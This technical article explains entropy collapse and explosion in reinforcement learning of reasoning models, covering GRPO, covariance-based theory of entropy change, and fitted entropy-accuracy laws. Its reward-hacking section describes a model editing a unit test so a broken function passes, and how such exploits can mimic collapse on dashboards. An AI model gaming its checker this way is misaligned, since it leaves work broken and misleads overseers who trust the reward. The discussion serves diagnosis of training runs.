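# Entropy collapse and entropy explosion in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

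## What policy entropy measures and how its two failures look

Policy entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about what to write next. Before writing each token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Entropy is close to zero when one entry holds nearly all the probability, and high when many entries share it. Engineers who use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning in mathematics and programming routinely track the average entropy over the text the model generates in training.

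In entropy collapse, policy entropy falls to near zero, often within a few hundred steps, and the model then gives almost the same answer every time it is given the same question. In entropy explosion, policy entropy rises uncontrollably until randomness overwhelms the learning signal, and in bad cases the text stops making sense. Both failures also disturb the reward curve, as does a model that has found a way to cheat its grader.

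### The training loop

The setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program, such as an answer checker or a unit test, gives the reward. The model being trained is called the "policy". RLVR work typically uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), or a close variant.

In each training step, the software draws a batch of prompts and freezes a copy of the current model, which generates a group of responses to each prompt. The checker compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The software converts the rewards into advantages and adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of better-than-average responses become more likely and the tokens of the rest less likely. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an openly published training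 system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts with 16 responses each and made 16 parameter updates from those responses before generating more.

The GRPO advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward. The group mean is the baseline, and the standard deviation in the denominator puts easy and hard prompts on a common scale. Every token of a response inherits the same advantage. If two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

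The update maximises a clipped objective $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and $J(\theta)$ is the average of these contributions, first over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, and finally over the prompts. The importance ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model divided by its probability under the frozen copy that wrote it. It equals 1 at the first update and drifts away from 1 as further updates reuse the same text.

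Together, the minimum and the clip stop a token's term in the objective from pushing its probability further once it passes a limit. Suppose the frozen copy gave a token probability 0.10, and both limits have their usual value of 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the upward push stops once the probability rises above 0.12, which is called clip-high. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops once the probability falls below 0.08, which is called clip-low. The probability can still move past either limit, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update from one token can change another's probability. The original GRPO uses a single $\varepsilon$ for both limits. Raising only the upper one is called clip-higher.

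The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises drift away from a fixed reference model. Many recent runs drop it, including those of *DAPO*.

This objective has no entropy term, so entropy changes as a side effect of raising or lowering the probabilities of individual tokens. In the covariance account, one step changes entropy by approximately the negative of the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and the changes in their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

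### From one token to the logged curve

At position $t$ the model has a probability $p_{t,j}$ for each entry $j$ in a vocabulary of size $V$. The token entropy is

$$H_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. $\exp(H)$ is easier to picture because it is the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty.

| Probabilities of the next token | $H$ in nats | $\exp(H)$ |
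|---|---|---|
| one token certain | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 |
| four tokens at 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |

Training software logs an average of these values. In the definition of Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, one averages $H_t$ over the positions of a response and then over the prompts $x$ of the batch $\mathcal D$:

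$$\mathcal H=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t$$

with $y$ the response to prompt $x$. The estimate is cheap. The model already computes the whole distribution at every position, so chance enters only through the choice of prompts and the responses the model happened to write. The result does depend on the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities, and two entropy curves are comparable only if the engineers computed both at the same temperature.

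The average is taken over a very uneven distribution. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, answer problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at over a million token positions. At 50.64% of them, entropy was below 0.01 nats, meaning the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had more than 0.672 nats, which is about the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. These uncertain positions tended to hold words like "however", "suppose" and "since", which can change the direction of an argument. The near-certain ones were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas. Wang and colleagues also found that RLVR mostly changes the entropy of the uncertain tokens and has little effect on the rest.

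Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, of which 950 are certain and 50 are forks with four equally likely continuations. The average entropy is 0.069 nats, equivalent to $\exp(0.069) \approx 1.07$ equally likely options per token, so the model looks almost deterministic. If training cuts each fork from four options to two, the average drops to 0.035 nats. This change is hardly visible on a plot whose axis runs from 0 to 1 nat, yet the model has lost half its options at every fork. A response without forks would also average 0.069 nats if every token had a 1.3% chance of slipping to a second choice, but that variation would be noise and wouldn't help exploration.

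The entropy of a whole response also depends on its length. For responses of fixed length, it is the average per-token entropy times the number of tokens. At 0.005 nats per token, a 300-token response has 1.5 nats of entropy, equivalent to a choice among between four and five equally likely responses. At 0.02 nats per token, a 5,000-token response has 100 nats, and the model will practically never write the same text twice. The logged per-token entropy is near zero in both cases.

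A fall in average entropy does not show whether the lost options were worth keeping. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) makes this its main criticism of the logged average. Suppose a model has four equally likely ways to attack a problem, two sound and two mistaken. Its entropy over approaches is 1.386 nats. Training that removes both mistaken approaches lowers the entropy to 0.693 nats. Removing one mistaken and one sound approach lowers it by the same amount, but the model still fails half the time and has one fewer way to succeed. The review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) accordingly advises reporting entropy alongside accuracy, response diversity, length and several other quantities. That seems right, and it applies equally to rising entropy, which may reflect only more varied wording.

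### Collapse and explosion on a dashboard

A typical dashboard plots reward, entropy, response length and a held-out score, which measures performance on problems or checks that the training reward does not use.

In a collapse, entropy drops steeply at the start and then slowly approaches zero. Reward and held-out accuracy rise quickly over the same steps, so the run looks successful at first, but then both plateau. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) defines collapse as a substantial decrease in entropy that ends at a markedly low level, with probability concentrated on a few tokens. Responses within a group also become more alike, and in the early runs of *DAPO*, the responses in some groups were nearly identical.

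The flattening is partly mechanical, because responses that are all alike earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and they contribute no policy gradient. This is harmless on a prompt the model always solves, but if the model gives the same wrong answer sixteen times, the group contains no better response to reinforce, and learning on that prompt stops. This exploration failure often shows more clearly in pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, than in mean@k, its average success rate over those attempts, because a model can become more reliable with the method it uses most while it loses the others.

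In an explosion, entropy rises. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy so random that noise dominates the gradient and training can no longer credit the right tokens for a success. Reward becomes erratic or falls. *DAPO* associates very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, and reports that entropy and response length grew together in an unhealthy way when the loss gave too little weight to long, bad responses. Longer responses also add noise to the reward, because a response cut off at the length limit is scored as a failure even if its reasoning was sound up to that point.

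In a milder case, a run by Wu and colleagues that used clip-higher, entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and volatile after step 100, while accuracy merely stopped improving. It would be hard to distinguish that run from an entropy collapse by its accuracy curve alone. Borderline cases are also hard to classify because none of the definitions includes a numerical threshold.

### Reward hacking

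Reward hacking means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward or checker without doing the intended task. Suppose the task is to repair a function that adds up prices, and the reward is 1 if the unit tests pass. The function returns 9 where a test expects 10. A model with write access to the whole folder can repair the function, or it can change the 10 to a 9 in the test file. Both earn a reward of 1, but the second is an exploit because it leaves the function broken.

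Researchers adopted verifiable rewards partly to avoid this problem, and both Cui and colleagues and the *DAPO* team give it as a reason for their choice. Verifiable rewards don't fully prevent it, because a program checks only what its author thought to check. Yu, Li and Wu point out that in mathematics, a reward of 1 means only that the checker accepted the final answer, and the steps before it may be invalid. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, which covers verifiable rewards, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call reward hacking a pervasive failure mode.

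When a run's reward climbs for 150 steps and then goes flat with entropy near zero, the cause could be collapse or a successful exploit. If every response edits the tests, for example, every response scores 1, all advantages vanish, and the responses look alike because they all contain the same trick. The height of the plateau helps somewhat to distinguish the two, since a fully general exploit takes reward to its maximum and collapse usually leaves it lower. But an exploit that works on only a third of the tasks also leaves reward below the maximum, and a model that solves the tasks without cheating will reach the maximum if they are easy.

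Sudden changes are also hard to interpret. A jump in reward may mean that the model has found an exploit, or that it has learned to put its answer where the checker reads it. A crash may come from an entropy explosion or from a more ordinary cause. In a single run with one random seed, Yu, Li and Wu saw accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fall from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses had begun to reach the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. They do not attribute the crash to an exploit or an entropy explosion.

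An engineer who mistakes a collapse for an exploit will waste time auditing a sound checker while training remains stalled. One who mistakes an exploit for a collapse may raise the entropy to restart exploration, and wider sampling can turn up further exploits as easily as better solutions. A gap between training reward and held-out score isn't enough to identify the problem. *DAPO* often found little correlation between final training reward and validation accuracy, and attributed this to overfitting. Someone usually has to read the responses to tell a collapse from an exploit.

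### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these failures varies in strength. Theory can prove which way a small update moves entropy, but under assumptions that real training meets only roughly. Records of many runs show how regularly entropy and accuracy move together, but not whether one drives the other or something else drives both. Establishing cause requires controlled experiments, in which researchers change one setting and hold the rest fixed, and the results apply only to the models and training lengths tested. A report from a single broken run proves that a failure can happen, but its explanation is usually an informed guess. Experiments with a deliberately exploitable reward give the most direct evidence for distinguishing reward hacking from entropy collapse and explosion, because the researchers know where the flaw is and can count how often the model uses it. However, a planted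 flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

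## The theory of why a training step lowers or raises entropy

According to the covariance account, whether a training step lowers or raises entropy depends on how probable each token was before the update and how much the update changed that token's logit. Later analyses start from the version by Cui and colleagues, who credit its central lemma and the result for natural policy gradient to an earlier derivation by Jiacai Liu (2025).

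### From logits to entropy

Consider a single position in a text. The model has a logit $z_a$ for each token $a$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because it cancels in the fraction. A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. For small logit changes $\Delta z_a$,

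$$\Delta p_a\approx p_a\big(\Delta z_a-\mathbb E[\Delta z]\big),\qquad \mathbb E[\Delta z]=\sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b$$

The derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to $p_a$ is $-(\log p_a+1)$. To first order, then, $\Delta H\approx-\sum_a(\log p_a+1)\,\Delta p_a$. The "+1" drops out because the probability changes sum to zero. Substituting the expression for $\Delta p_a$ gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a p_a\log p_a\big(\Delta z_a-\mathbb E[\Delta z]\big)=-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p_a,\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

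The sum is the covariance of the two quantities, with each token weighted by its probability. If the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

The identity holds for any small change in the logits, whether or not reinforcement learning produced it. The training algorithm affects entropy through $\Delta z_a$.

Cui and colleagues work this out for a "tabular" softmax policy, in which every combination of context and token has a logit of its own, as in a lookup table. Let $A_a$ be the advantage of token $a$, the amount by which responses that continue with $a$ beat the average response from this position. Plain policy gradient moves each logit in the direction that raises expected reward. With learning rate $\eta$,

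$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,p_a A_a,\qquad \Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\ p_aA_a)$$

The factor $p_a$ is there because the model samples a rare token rarely, and so seldom updates it. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the distribution moves, not by how far the parameters move, and this removes the factor:

$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,A_a,\qquad \Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\ A_a)$$

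Natural gradients take too much computation for routine use on language models, but the formula is easier to work with and the direction of the effect is usually the same.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so $H$ is 0.802 nats. The reward is 1 for the most likely token and 0 for the others, so the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. One natural-gradient step with $\eta=0.5$ changes the logits by 0.15, −0.35 and −0.35.

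The average log-probability is $-H$, or −0.802. The common token's log-probability lies 0.445 above that average, and the other two lie 0.808 and 1.501 below it. The covariance is therefore

$$0.7(0.445)(0.15)+0.2(-0.808)(-0.35)+0.1(-1.501)(-0.35)=0.156$$

and the first-order prediction is a fall of 0.156 nats. Recomputing the softmax gives probabilities of 0.794, 0.138 and 0.069 and an entropy of 0.640, an actual fall of 0.161. If the reward goes only to the rare token, the probabilities become 0.657, 0.188 and 0.155 and entropy rises to 0.879. Reversing the sign of each reward gives the two remaining cases.

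| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common token (0.7) | entropy falls: predicted −0.156, actual −0.161 | entropy rises: predicted +0.156, actual +0.140 |
| Rare token (0.1) | entropy rises: predicted +0.075, actual +0.077 | entropy falls: predicted −0.075, actual −0.070 |

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the cases in the top row exploitation and error correction, and those in the bottom row exploration and suppression. It describes entropy collapse as a state in which exploitation and suppression consistently outweigh the other two.

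Under plain policy gradient, the same rewards would change entropy less. The predicted changes are −0.049 for rewarding the common token and +0.016 for rewarding the rare one, a ratio in size of about three to one instead of two to one.

A rare token becomes common if training keeps rewarding it. When the natural-gradient step that rewards only the token that started at probability 0.1 is repeated, entropy rises to 0.990 after three steps. It falls to 0.783 by the sixth step, below where it started, and to 0.25 by the tenth. Learning something new can therefore raise entropy for a while before lowering it as the model learns it thoroughly.

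### Where "common" begins

In the example, the token with probability 0.2 belongs with the rare one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derived the dividing line. If only token $k$'s logit changes, by an amount $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Delta H\approx-\varepsilon S_k,\qquad S_k=p_k\,(H+\log p_k)$$

They call $S_k$ the discriminator score. It is positive when $p_k$ exceeds $e^{-H}$ and negative when $p_k$ is smaller. Since $e^{H}$ is the equivalent number of equally likely options, this threshold is the probability each of those options would have. For the three tokens, the threshold is 0.449. At a position with 2 nats of entropy it is 0.135, so a token with probability 0.3 would count as common there.

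A GRPO update moves more than one logit. It increases the log-probability of the token that the model happened to sample, or decreases it if the advantage is negative, and this shifts every other logit slightly the opposite way. With $\alpha$ for the product of learning rate, importance ratio and advantage, the result is

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\Big(S_k-\sum_i p_iS_i\Big)$$

The effect on entropy now depends on whether the sampled token's score is above or below the average score at that position. The three tokens have scores of 0.312, −0.162 and −0.150, and the average is 0.171. The common token is 0.141 above the average and the rare token is 0.321 below it. Each sample of the rare token therefore moves entropy more than twice as far as a sample of the common one, but the model samples the common token seven times as often.

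These differences cancel over many samples. They are 0.141 for the common token, −0.332 for the middle one and −0.321 for the rare one, and their average weighted by the tokens' probabilities is zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that this always happens when the model trains on its own fresh samples. Sampling common tokens more often is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. To first order, entropy drifts only if advantage and probability are related. Putting the advantages back in and averaging over samples recovers the covariance formula for plain policy gradient.

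The formula is easier to use in practice than the covariance. Computing the exact covariance at a position requires an advantage for every possible token, but GRPO provides advantages only for tokens the model sampled. The discriminator score needs only the sampled token's advantage and the probabilities, which the software has already computed.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

Advantage and probability are related because the responses a pretrained model gives higher probability are more often right. Cui and colleagues describe the model's confidence as well calibrated on the training problems early in a run. If the three tokens, from most to least probable, lead to a correct answer 60%, 40% and 30% of the time, the natural-gradient step lowers entropy by about 0.039 nats. If the success rates are reversed, it raises entropy by about 0.031 nats.

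This also explains why entropy falls even when every update uses fresh samples. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that strictly on-policy training avoids the amplification caused by reusing old samples, but a model that is already well calibrated to the reward will still lose entropy. Clipping operates only when samples are reused, and it adds a separate bias.

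Cui and colleagues also sorted training prompts by the model's accuracy and found higher covariance on the easier ones. On hard prompts, the model's preferred answer is less often correct, so the reward less consistently reinforces what is already likely.

Individual tokens push entropy in opposite directions, and the net change is small compared with these opposing effects. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues computed a covariance score for each token, the product of its centred log-probability and its centred advantage. The top half of tokens averaged 0.152, but the average over all tokens was only 0.003, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The top 0.2% averaged 3.112, so they contributed about twice the net total, and leaving them out would make the sum negative. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two entropy-control methods by the same team, build on this concentration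 of covariance in a few tokens.

Hao and colleagues separated the opposing effects on entropy by training on only correct or only wrong responses. Most sampled tokens are common ones, so updates from correct responses fall mainly in the exploitation case and updates from wrong responses mainly in the error-correction case. As expected from the table, entropy collapsed rapidly with only correct responses and stayed high with only wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO trains on both, and calibration determines which effect is stronger.

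Successful training would tend to calibrate a model that didn't start out calibrated. If an unlikely token earns rewards, it becomes likely, and every further reward for it then reduces entropy. Petrenko and colleagues note that the optimal policy for a finite decision problem can always be deterministic, so some loss of entropy is expected when training succeeds. The theory explains well why entropy falls, but not how fast it falls, which depends on the learning rate, the data and how often the software reuses each batch.

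### How well the predictions match measured entropy

Cui and colleagues tested the policy-gradient version by running on-policy GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. They treated each whole response as a single action, divided its log-probability by its length, computed the covariance within each group of responses, and averaged over the prompts in a batch. They plotted this covariance beside the measured drop in entropy at each step. Both were large early in training and later settled at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which the theory requires for entropy to fall steadily.

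The paper's abstract calls the match exact, which seems too strong. The evidence is two curves with similar shapes, and many quantities in a training run start large and then level off. The measured covariance is also a stand-in for the one in the theorem, since it concerns length-normalised responses, while the logged entropy is averaged over tokens. The check makes the account plausible for one model, but a different mechanism with the same timing could have produced a similar plot.

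Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a more demanding test by intervening in training. They trained Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems and kept only the updates from tokens whose discriminator score had a chosen sign. In correct responses, keeping only positive-score tokens lowered entropy, and keeping only negative-score tokens raised it. In wrong responses, both effects reversed. When they removed the positive-score tokens of correct responses from otherwise normal training, entropy rose uncontrollably. An incidental correlation would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the sign of the score seems to identify which updates raise or lower entropy.

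Size is harder to predict than sign. Hao and colleagues derived another estimate for individual tokens. For a sampled token that clipping leaves alone, and with the current model close to the one that generated the text, it is

$$\Delta H\approx-\frac{\eta}{L}\,A\,p_k(1-p_k)(\log p_k+H)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the group of responses. They compared it with the measured entropy change at each token during standard GRPO training, and did the same for an estimate based on the covariance score of Cui and colleagues.

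| Model | Covariance score: Pearson / Spearman | Estimate by Hao and colleagues: Pearson / Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.42 / 0.65 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.39 / 0.72 |
| Math-7B | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.61 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. The covariance score has almost no relation to what happened at individual tokens.

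Hao and colleagues trace this failure to the assumption that entropy is uniform across the queries in a batch, so it doesn't refute the covariance identity. The identity compares a token's log-probability with the average at the same position, but the practical score compares it with the average over the whole batch. For example, a word ending with probability 0.999 has a log-probability far above the batch average, so it gets a high covariance score in a correct response, even though that position has almost no entropy left to lose. These errors may partly cancel in a batch average, but they matter a good deal when someone uses the score to choose individual tokens.

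The newer estimate is also less accurate than its description as an accurate closed-form estimator suggests. Its Pearson correlation of 0.42 means that it accounts for about 18% of the variance. It ranks tokens reasonably well, but most of the variation in size comes from something it omits or gets wrong.

One likely source of error is the treatment of the other logits. The formula of Hao and colleagues changes only the sampled token's logit, while that of Wang, Xie and colleagues includes the compensating shifts in the other logits. The two formulas usually, but not always, agree on the sign of the entropy change. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, and a sample of the second is rewarded. Entropy falls under the simpler formula but rises under the fuller one, because the update also brings the probabilities of the two leading tokens closer together. The fuller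 formula is correct for a softmax whose logits are free parameters.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these formulas are first-order approximations. In the three-token example, the error was about 3% for rewarding the common token and about 10% for penalising it. With a step ten times as large, rewarding the common token would lower entropy by 0.78 nats, but the formula gives 1.56 nats, almost twice the distribution's initial entropy.

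Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that real steps are small enough for the approximation to hold because learning rates are around one in a million. This is only partly reassuring, since the learning rate governs the change in each parameter and a logit depends on billions of parameters. Clipping occurs in ordinary runs, so some tokens' probabilities change by 20% or more before the software generates new text. The approximation is probably good for most tokens, but the tokens whose probabilities change most also matter most for entropy.

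A language model isn't a lookup table, either. Its tokens share parameters, so increasing the probability of "therefore" may also increase that of "hence". Petrenko and colleagues derived a version that allows for this:

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a,a'}\big[A_a\,(\log p_{a'}+H)\;u_a^{\top}u_{a'}\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $a$ and $a'$ are tokens drawn independently from the model's distribution, and $u_a$ is the gradient of $\log p_a$ with respect to all the model's parameters. The product $u_a^{\top}u_{a'}$ measures how much an update that changes one token's log-probability also changes the other's. If different tokens don't interact, the expression reduces to an average of advantage times centred log-probability times probability, the same form as for the lookup table.

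That version still concerns a single position. The same algebra works when $a$ and $a'$ belong to different positions, and then describes how training on one problem changes entropy on another, but evaluating it for every pair of positions in a batch would be impractical. Wang, Xie and colleagues call a rigorous model of this interference an open challenge. They expect the sum of single-token effects to dominate at small learning rates, and the results of their interventions support this for the direction of the entropy change. Hao and colleagues measured only modest correlations, so interference could still substantially affect the size of the change.

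Most training software uses Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient, so $\eta p_aA_a$ only approximates the logit changes. The identity in terms of $\Delta z_a$ still applies, because it holds for any small logit change.

The derivation also does not account for changes in which positions the model reaches, because it compares entropy before and after an update at fixed positions. Suppose the model opens a solution with method X 70% of the time, after which the text is completely determined, and with method Y 30% of the time, after which it chooses among four equally likely continuations. The entropy of the whole response is 0.611 nats from the opening plus 0.416 from the later choice. If training raises X to 80% and leaves the four continuations equally likely, the opening's contribution falls by 0.110 nats and the later choice's by 0.139. More than half of the loss therefore comes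 from the later choice, whose own probabilities did not change, because the model reaches it less often.

A lemma in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives a formula for the gradient of whole-response entropy, in which each token's contribution depends on the log-probabilities of that token and all the tokens after it. Rewarding a rare token can therefore still lower the entropy of the response, if that token leads into text where the model has few choices.

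### Entropy bonuses in the same framework

The covariance account also gives a way to compare remedies. An entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$ adds $-\eta\lambda\log p_a$ to each logit under natural policy gradient, apart from a constant that has no effect. Substituting this into the identity gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,A_a)+\eta\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\log p_a)$$

A variance can't be negative, so the entropy bonus never pushes entropy down. But its effect shrinks as the model approaches certainty, because the variance goes to zero, so a bonus is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

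The entropy bonus also changes what the model learns to do. With a fixed $\lambda$, training at a single position settles where $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{r_a/\lambda}$, with $r_a$ the expected reward after token $a$. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 raises the chance of success by 0.05, all the others are equally bad, and $\lambda$ is 0.005. The good token ends up with a probability of only 18%, because the bonus rewards spreading probability over the other 99,999.

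Lei and Baehr (2026), in *A Comparative Theoretical Analysis Of Entropy Control Methods In Reinforcement Learning*, describe the effect of an entropy bonus as a dense, persistent bias that leads to suboptimal policies. They argue that covariance-based methods restrain only a small set of tokens and become unbiased in the long run if the strength of the restraint gradually falls to zero. The methods do differ in how many tokens they affect, but the argument about long-run bias is less decisive, since the bias of an entropy bonus also disappears if its weight falls to zero. A proof about where training eventually converges also doesn't show which method works better over a few thousand steps.

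### Whether the lost entropy was useful

The covariance depends only on the tokens' probabilities and advantages. Like the logged average, it therefore doesn't distinguish losing a redundant synonym from losing a useful proof strategy.

Advantages come from the checker, so the account also doesn't distinguish a solution from an exploit. A rare trick that the checker wrongly accepts has a low probability and a positive advantage. Rewarding the trick raises entropy at first and lowers it once the trick is common, as with the rare token in the example. Entropy would change the same way for a rare but correct method. An entropy curve can thus show that the model is concentrating on something the checker rewards, but not whether that is a solution or an exploit.

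The theory doesn't specify a best level of entropy either. Raising entropy helped in some studies, while lowering it helped in others. To explain this conflict, *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* proposes that the effect of changing entropy depends on how far the distributions of successful and unsuccessful responses differ. If so, two runs with the same entropy could need opposite corrections.

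## Entropy and accuracy recorded over many training runs

The covariance account predicts whether an update lowers entropy, but not how fast entropy falls over a whole run or how accuracy changes meanwhile. Cui and colleagues recorded entropy and accuracy while training 11 base models (models without instruction tuning) on mathematics or programming problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The team used the usual clipping limits of 0.2, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for drift from a reference model. Weaker families got easier problems, so results from different families aren't directly comparable.

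Every run ended in entropy collapse and a plateau in validation accuracy. The averages over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps were:

| Part of training | Share of total entropy loss | Share of total accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| first 200 steps | 73% | 76% |
| first 800 steps | 94% | 93% |

Only 7% of the accuracy gain came in the last 1,600 steps, which were two-thirds of the training. If a run gained 20 percentage points overall, 1.4 of those points would have come in these steps.

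### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve describes each run:

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $\mathcal H$ is policy entropy on the training prompts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants they fitted for each model and training set. Measuring entropy and accuracy on different problems is probably harmless, because Hao and colleagues found that entropy on training prompts is a good estimate of entropy on unseen ones.

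Suppose $a$ is 0.25 and $b$ is 0.65. Accuracy is then 19% at 0.6 nats, 37% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so the ceiling is 40%, or $b-a$ in general. The slope of the curve is $-a\,e^{\mathcal H}$, so each further drop in entropy of the same size raises accuracy by less than the last.

The law fits more than 200 data points with only two constants. This is stronger evidence of a steady relationship between entropy and accuracy than of an exponential one, because the runs spent most of their steps at low entropy, where $e^{\mathcal H}$ is close to $1+\mathcal H$ and the law is nearly a straight line. At 0.2 nats, the line and the curve in the example differ by only half a percentage point.

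For Qwen2.5-7B, three training algorithms that compute advantages differently gave the same curve, but changing the training data changed the curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $a$ and $b$ changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues propose using this trend to predict a large model's final accuracy from small ones, though the study covered only five model sizes in the family, which is few for an extrapolation.

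They also fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, about 15% of the total, and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The root-mean-square error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For the final step alone, it was 0.5 and 1.9 points, respectively.

These errors are small, but the task was easier than it sounds. If these runs followed the average course, more than three-quarters of the accuracy gain came in the first 15% of steps, so only the rest was left to predict, as accuracy levelled off. A fair test would compare the curve with a simpler forecast, such as a small fixed gain after step 36. The law also predicts accuracy from entropy alone, so forecasting accuracy at a given step requires the entropy at that step. This hardly matters at the end of a run with no intervention to control entropy, because entropy is close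 to zero and the forecast is the law's maximum accuracy.

### What untouched runs can show about cause

Cui and colleagues interpret the law as causal, meaning that the model gains performance by losing entropy and stops improving because the entropy runs out. If that is right, accuracy shouldn't rise unless entropy falls, and a model that loses entropy more slowly should have more left to gain.

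Runs without intervention can't test either claim. In such a run, entropy falls and accuracy rises, and any two quantities that change quickly at first and then settle will lie close to a smooth curve when plotted against each other. The 200 points add little evidence because they are successive states of one model, not independent observations. The two changes also have an obvious common cause, since rewarding correct answers that are already likely makes the model more accurate and, by the covariance account, lowers entropy. Entropy may therefore only indicate how far training has progressed.

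The law need not hold once someone controls entropy directly, because entropy may track performance without causing it. Cui and colleagues note that other groups, using different models or off-policy data, saw different entropy patterns, and that in their own interventions the level of entropy had no visible relation to performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also points to conflicting results in the literature and treats a direct causal link between entropy and performance as an open question. For now, the law describes one kind of run well and helps researchers judge when such a run has little left to gain, but the ceiling is not a proven limit on what the model could learn with a different training method.

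### Why collapse flattens the reward curve

Collapse can nonetheless stop learning, because a group whose responses all earn the same reward has zero advantages and gives no signal. The share of such groups is easy to calculate. Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$. All $G$ responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the prompt | Groups of 8 without a signal | Groups of 16 without a signal |
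|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gives as little signal as one it solves 99% of the time. A loss of variety can therefore halt training even when the average reward is far from its maximum. For example, if the model solves each of 100 prompts half the time, then with groups of 8, fewer than one prompt on average gives no signal. If the model instead settles on a single answer to each prompt, right for 50 and wrong for the other 50, and gets a different result only 1% of the time, the average reward is still 0.5, but about 92 of the 100 groups give no signal.

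Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong responses, but they require generating more text. Cui and colleagues dropped the prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. This keeps uninformative groups out of the update but doesn't make informative ones more common. If the model's accuracy on each prompt were 99% or 1%, the software would have to sample about 13 prompts to find one it could use.

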